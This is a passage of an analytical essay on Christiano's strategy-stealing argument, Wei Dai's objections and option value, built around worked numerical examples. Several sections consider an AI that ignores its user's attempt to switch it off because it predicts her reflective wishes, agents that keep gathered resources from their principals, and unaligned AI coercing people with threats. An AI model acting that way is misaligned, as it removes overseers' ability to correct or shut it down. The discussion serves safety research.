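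On this premise, speed matters mainly because it affects relative shares. People without rivals would have almost no reason to hurry, and even less reason to give up something irreplaceable to grow faster. The case for haste therefore depends on the threat of preemption.

The premise also applies only over very long periods. If the trustee's fund grows by 5 per cent a year, it will be worth 2.65 times as much in twenty years, when the children need it, so growth matters to her even if nobody else wants the wood.

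### What the growth uses up

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, raised several objections in the comments on Christiano's post. One, which is close to the trustee's problem, is that an unaligned AI might use up things people would have valued to get resources it can use. If an aligned AI did the same, people might discover what they wanted only after it was gone.

Wei Dai then withdrew the objection, because Christiano expected the interim arrangement to end, perhaps within 1,000 years, before people used most of the universe's resources. That is a good answer for distant galaxies, which will still be there, but a poor one for an old wood or a rare species, which can disappear in a decade. So the objection seems stronger for unique things on Earth than Wei Dai allowed.

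He also suggested that the most effective way to gain resources might involve creating minds that suffer. People could match that strategy only by causing suffering that no later decision could put right.

Christiano partly answers this worry by saying that the AI should pursue the kinds of resources its user considers valuable, without causing harm the user would consider serious. That condition would protect the wood if the user thought of it. But it also rules out strategies that a less scrupulous rival could use. If some of those are the most effective, the aligned AI will fall behind.

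Wei Dai's main objection concerns corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He argues that an AI that respects its user's short-term wishes will also go along with her mistakes, and will lose ground to AI systems that plan further ahead. Suppose she is playing chess against a superhuman AI and can see that it is taking the better positions. Seeing this won't help her unless she lets another AI choose all her moves, playing to win and ignoring her ideas about how to do it.

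Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of wish in mind than starting a car company. The user would tell the AI to make money and ensure that she stayed in control of it, or simply to gain influence she could use to get what she wanted.

Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier work had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" to mean narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that the narrow systems were only steps in training a more capable one. He used "preferences" to mean what the user would want on reflection, because she may be unable to tell whether she is in control.

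This answer makes the plan more competitive, but it requires the AI to predict some of what its user would think after reflection, and the point of accumulating first was to leave such questions open. The AI doesn't need to predict all of her final values, since staying alive, informed and in charge would help with most of them. But if it wrongly concludes that on reflection she would want it to keep running, it may ignore her when she tries to switch it off. Christiano accepts that it may be safer to make an AI corrigible in every case, even where the user wouldn't choose that on reflection.

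They also disagree about how much people would lose by caring about the present. Christiano concedes that people who care less about the long term than an unaligned AI does will get a smaller share of the future, but he treats this as a one-time loss. Wei Dai replies that a one-time loss could still forfeit much of what the future might be worth. The size of the loss depends on how much each side starts with. If people hold 99 per cent of resources and spend half of them on themselves, their share of what remains falls only to 98 per cent, but if they start with 50 per cent, it falls to a third.

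### Growth that favours some values

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, uses "strategy-stealing" to describe a single AI that is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want. An AI might sincerely try to help everyone and still be better at serving values that are easy to specify. Those values would then gain resources at the expense of the others.

Suppose two groups of people each have 50 units of resources. One wants higher output, which the AI can measure, and the other wants closer communities, which it can't. The AI triples the first group's resources and increases the second group's by half. The first group now has 150 units and the second 75, so an even split has become two to one. The two groups may believe they have postponed deciding what to aim for, but the unequal growth has already settled part of that question.

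The AI could hold back on the values it understands well until it understands the rest. If both groups' resources grew by half, the split would stay even, but the total would be 150 instead of 225. A rival that didn't hold back would gain on both groups.

Christiano describes a similar danger for institutions. Large groups of people may work much better when they pursue something like a short-term metric. If so, institutions that pursue one will have a lasting advantage. He worries about this less than about AI alignment, partly because he thinks institutions are still considerably weaker than individual people in the relevant sense.

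### A site that can be used once

A simple example, with numbers invented purely for illustration, brings the main considerations together. An agent looks after a site for principals who don't yet know their final values. If it uses the site now, it gains 1.5 units of general resources, which serve any purpose equally well. If it leaves the site alone, the principals learn their values before they decide what to do with it. They can then use it for 1.2, which is less than 1.5 because they have missed some growth. But there is an even chance that they will want the site intact, and it is then worth $W$ to them. If they learn in time, leaving the site is worth

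$$\tfrac12\times 1.2+\tfrac12\max\{W,\,1.2\}$$

If they have to decide without learning, it is worth the larger of 1.2 and $W/2$.

| Worth of the intact site, $W$ | Use it now | Leave it, values learned | Leave it, values not learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The agent should keep the site if $W$ is above 1.8 with learning, or above 3 without it. Between those two figures, only the prospect of learning justifies keeping the site. When $W$ is 2.4, the quasi-option value is 0.6 and the growth forgone is 0.3, so keeping the site is better by 0.3.

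In the first row, nobody could want the site intact, so the agent should use it now. Many resources are probably like this, since few people would value iron ore more for being left in the ground. The theory of waiting therefore gives a reason against accumulation only when accumulating destroys something the principals might later prefer to have kept.

The third row assumes that the principals are certain to learn their values in time and that nobody else can take the site. If their chance of learning in time is $p$ and the chance of losing the site to a rival first is $q$, leaving it is worth

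$$(1-q)(1.2+0.6p)$$

With no rivals, keeping is better than using only if $p$ is above 1/2. If learning is certain, keeping is better only if $q$ is below 1/6. The next table gives the limit on $q$ when learning is also uncertain.

| Chance of learning in time | Keep the site only if the chance of loss is below |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 9.1% |
| 60% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 0% |

Even a small chance of losing the site can therefore make it not worth keeping, especially when the principals may learn too little to use the option. They can tolerate even less risk if the rival's gain harms them. If learning is certain but losing the site would leave them 1.5 worse off than having nothing, the highest chance of loss they can tolerate is 9.1 per cent.

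But the agent may be able to protect the site without using it. If the chance of loss is one in three, leaving the site unguarded is worth only 1.2, but if a guard removes the risk, the agent should pay up to 0.3 for one and keep the site. Someone who says competition forces us to use a resource now should also explain why nobody can protect it more cheaply.

If there are no rivals, Christiano's premise about growth strengthens the case for keeping the site. If waiting loses almost no value, the principals can still get nearly 1.5 from using the site later, so the agent should keep it whenever $W$ is above about 1.5, instead of 1.8.

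An agent with many sites can use some and leave others. Suppose it has a hundred sites, ninety with a $W$ of 0 and ten with a $W$ of 2.4, and that the principals are certain to learn and there are no rivals. Using all the sites now yields 150, leaving them all is worth 126, and using the ninety while leaving the ten is worth 153. Accumulating from every site is therefore better than preserving every site, but sorting them is better than both if it costs less than 3.

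The sorting depends on $W$, the exchange rate between an intact site and general resources, which may be the hardest number to estimate. If people's tastes differ, or depend on what they grew up with, there may be no agreed rate. $W$ may also rise as the principals become richer, as the value of the old wood did. If it does, an agent that estimates $W$ at today's level of wealth will tend to use too many sites.

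### Resources that suit some ends better than others

Instead of gaining general resources, the agent could build a specialised asset worth 2 for one of two equally likely ends and $2c$ for the other. The fraction $c$ is the asset's convertibility, the share of its value it keeps when its owner uses it for a different end. The asset is worth $1+c$ on average, so it is better than 1.5 units of general resources only if $c$ is above 1/2.

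The agent's confidence matters too. If the agent thinks the first end is 75 per cent likely, the specialised asset is worth 1.5 even if it is useless for the second end, and more if any of it can be converted.

The relevant $c$ is the asset's convertibility at the time of the decision. If $c$ is 0.75 today but falls by 10 per cent a year as the asset becomes harder to adapt, it will be 0.49 after four years. An agent that chose the asset for its flexibility would then have done better with general resources.

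Money is highly convertible for most purposes, but other kinds of influence are flexible too. Wei Dai also mentions reputations, strategic locations and technologies that take a long time to develop. A reputation for keeping promises, for instance, would help with almost any goal, though nobody can sell it. It takes years to build, so principals who don't start until they know their values may have to do without it.

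Resources are also general only relative to the ends someone has in mind. If the 1.5 units were only half as useful for the second end, they would be worth 1.125 on average, and the specialised asset would be better whenever $c$ was above 1/8. An agent that calls its resources flexible should therefore be able to list the ends they would serve, including some it thinks unlikely.

### Will anyone make the later decision?

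Adner and Levinthal warn that not every staged decision is a real option, and their warning applies to this plan too. If the trustee sells the wood, the loss is already complete, and the children may never make their decision if she hasn't set a date for it.

Growth itself can be a reason never to decide. Suppose the fund grows by 5 per cent a year, and the trustee requires 4 per cent more next year to make up for a year's delay. Spending the money next year is then about 1 per cent better than spending it now. The same is true every year, so she never spends anything and the children never benefit. In McDonald and Siegel's model, too, a firm that loses nothing by waiting never invests.

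To avoid this, a plan to decide later needs something that ends the accumulation, such as a date, a target or the answer to a particular question. Tewari recommended the same for firms running AI pilots. The trustee could write into the deed that the children will meet when the youngest turns thirty, and that the fund will then start paying out unless they agree otherwise.

Somebody also has to do the learning. In the site example, the principals learned their values without using any resources. Suppose instead that learning takes 0.2 worth of advice, discussion and time to think. Leaving the site is then worth 1.6 when $W$ is 2.4, which is still better than using it. If an agent leaves the site and skips the reflection, it keeps the 0.2 but ends up with only 1.2. So a plan that puts everything into growth and nothing into helping the agent's principals work out what they want is more fairly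 described as accumulation alone.

The principals also have to survive with their judgment intact. Several of Christiano's eleven failures concern this. An AI that cares only about making paperclips could threaten people with an engineered plague, and they might have no equivalent threat. If an aligned AI is meant to do whatever a certain person wants, someone can redirect it by changing that person's mind. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with most of the world, but they may be unwilling, and it would be a strange way to find out what they value. Christiano also considers putting people into cold storage and reviving them later, which he thinks would work but almost certainly won't be necessary.

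Finally, the principals have to keep the right to decide. Work on power-seeking suggests that an agent could have its own reasons to keep the resources it has gathered, and if the principals can't take those resources back, the agent holds the option to decide how they are used.

### Will they make it well?

Longtermists, who think that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in what we do now, have debated a similar question for years. Some are unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad overall. According to one argument, we should still prevent human extinction, because later generations will know more and can always choose to end humanity, whereas extinction is permanent.

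In *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, Rozendal (2019) traces the argument to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Bostrom wrote that people who are uncertain about their ultimate aims should preserve, and ideally improve, their ability to recognise value and steer the future. MacAskill pointed out that if humanity survives, it keeps the option of letting itself go extinct later.

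In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) defend efforts to prevent extinction but give this argument little weight. They consider the choice of whether to settle space. Later agents could choose better than we can if they had better values, understood the consequences better, or were more willing and able to act on moral reasons. A little progress in each respect wouldn't be enough. To hold back, they might have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group from going ahead.

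Agents who met these conditions would probably settle space fairly well anyway. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the expected future harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who wouldn't stop.

| Who is in charge, and what future results | Probability | Value if nobody stops | Would they stop? | Expected gain from being able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise agents, good future | 54% | 10 | no | 0 |
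| Wise agents, bad future | 6% | −2 | yes | 0.12 |
| Indifferent or malicious agents, bad future | 40% | −10 | no | 0 |

The option would be worth another 4 if the agents in the last row also stopped, so nearly all of its potential value is in the futures where nobody will use it.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also built a model of these considerations. When they were 90 per cent confident that the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, they estimated that the option was worth 0.07. If the possible values follow a normal distribution, a decision-maker who always stopped the bad futures would gain about 0.22. Their estimate is about a third of that, which is less than the argument implies but not negligible.

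Rozendal similarly argues that the option to change course has value only if later generations are able and willing to use it, and that in such a world the future would probably look good anyway. Rozendal presents this as a criticism of the claim that preserving our ability to steer has great option value, but it seems to be a stronger objection to the claim that survival preserves that ability. Bostrom could agree that people who survive without wisdom or coordination have lost what he wanted to preserve.

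A later forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023), applies the objection to s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). It concludes that some resources should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance, because future agents can't be relied on to avoid them. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues that most future suffering will probably come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, not from careful decisions. Gloor still thinks option value adds quite a lot to the case for preventing extinction. For example, our descendants will know more about the world, and there will still be some harm to reduce even after long reflection.

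Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, argues that if people settle space before reflecting together on what they value, the distances between their civilisations may leave them unable to coordinate on any moral priority. Accumulating first by expanding into space would then give them more resources but take away their ability to decide jointly how to use them.

One commenter on the post points out that keeping options open also keeps open the option of losing control. This is consistent with the proof that quasi-option value is never negative, because the proof assumes that whoever chooses later shares the aims of whoever is valuing the option now. Another commenter says that the argument works best for a person keeping her own options open, since humanity as a whole might choose very differently from her. For example, she would take little comfort in paperclip-making machines reflecting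 at length on whether their paperclips should be green or blue.

Another reader objects that the title claims too much, because people can keep options open in ways other than preventing extinction, and that seems right. The critics show that survival alone doesn't ensure a good later decision, and the same is true of wealth. But their argument doesn't weaken the case for leaving a wood standing for children who will be free to decide.

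The value of flexible resources may depend even more on who controls them, because they serve a bad purpose as easily as a good one. In the site example with $W = 0$, using the site now gave 1.5 and leaving it gave 1.2. Let $h$ be the chance that the people who later control the resources will use them well, and suppose that otherwise each unit will do as much harm as it would have done good. Using the site now is then worth $1.5(2h-1)$ and leaving it $1.2(2h-1)$, so accumulating faster is better only if $h$ is above 1/2. Below that, the agent would be adding to the power of people who are more likely to misuse it than to use it well.

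Those figures are probably too pessimistic. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that agents who don't share our values will mostly want things we consider neutral, since there are far more ways for values to differ from ours than to be their exact opposite. If bad controllers merely waste the resources, using the site now is worth $1.5h$, which is better than leaving it, however small $h$ is. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz also warn that indifferent agents can do great harm as a side effect of getting what they want, as people have done to animals on factory farms.

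The agent may therefore do better to improve the later decision than to gather more resources for it. If bad controllers do as much harm as good ones do good, and $h$ is 60 per cent, the 1.5 units are worth 0.3. Raising $h$ to 70 per cent doubles that to 0.6, as would doubling the resources. If bad controllers only waste what they get, the same improvement in $h$ raises the value by a sixth, from 0.9 to 1.05, while doubling the resources would double it.
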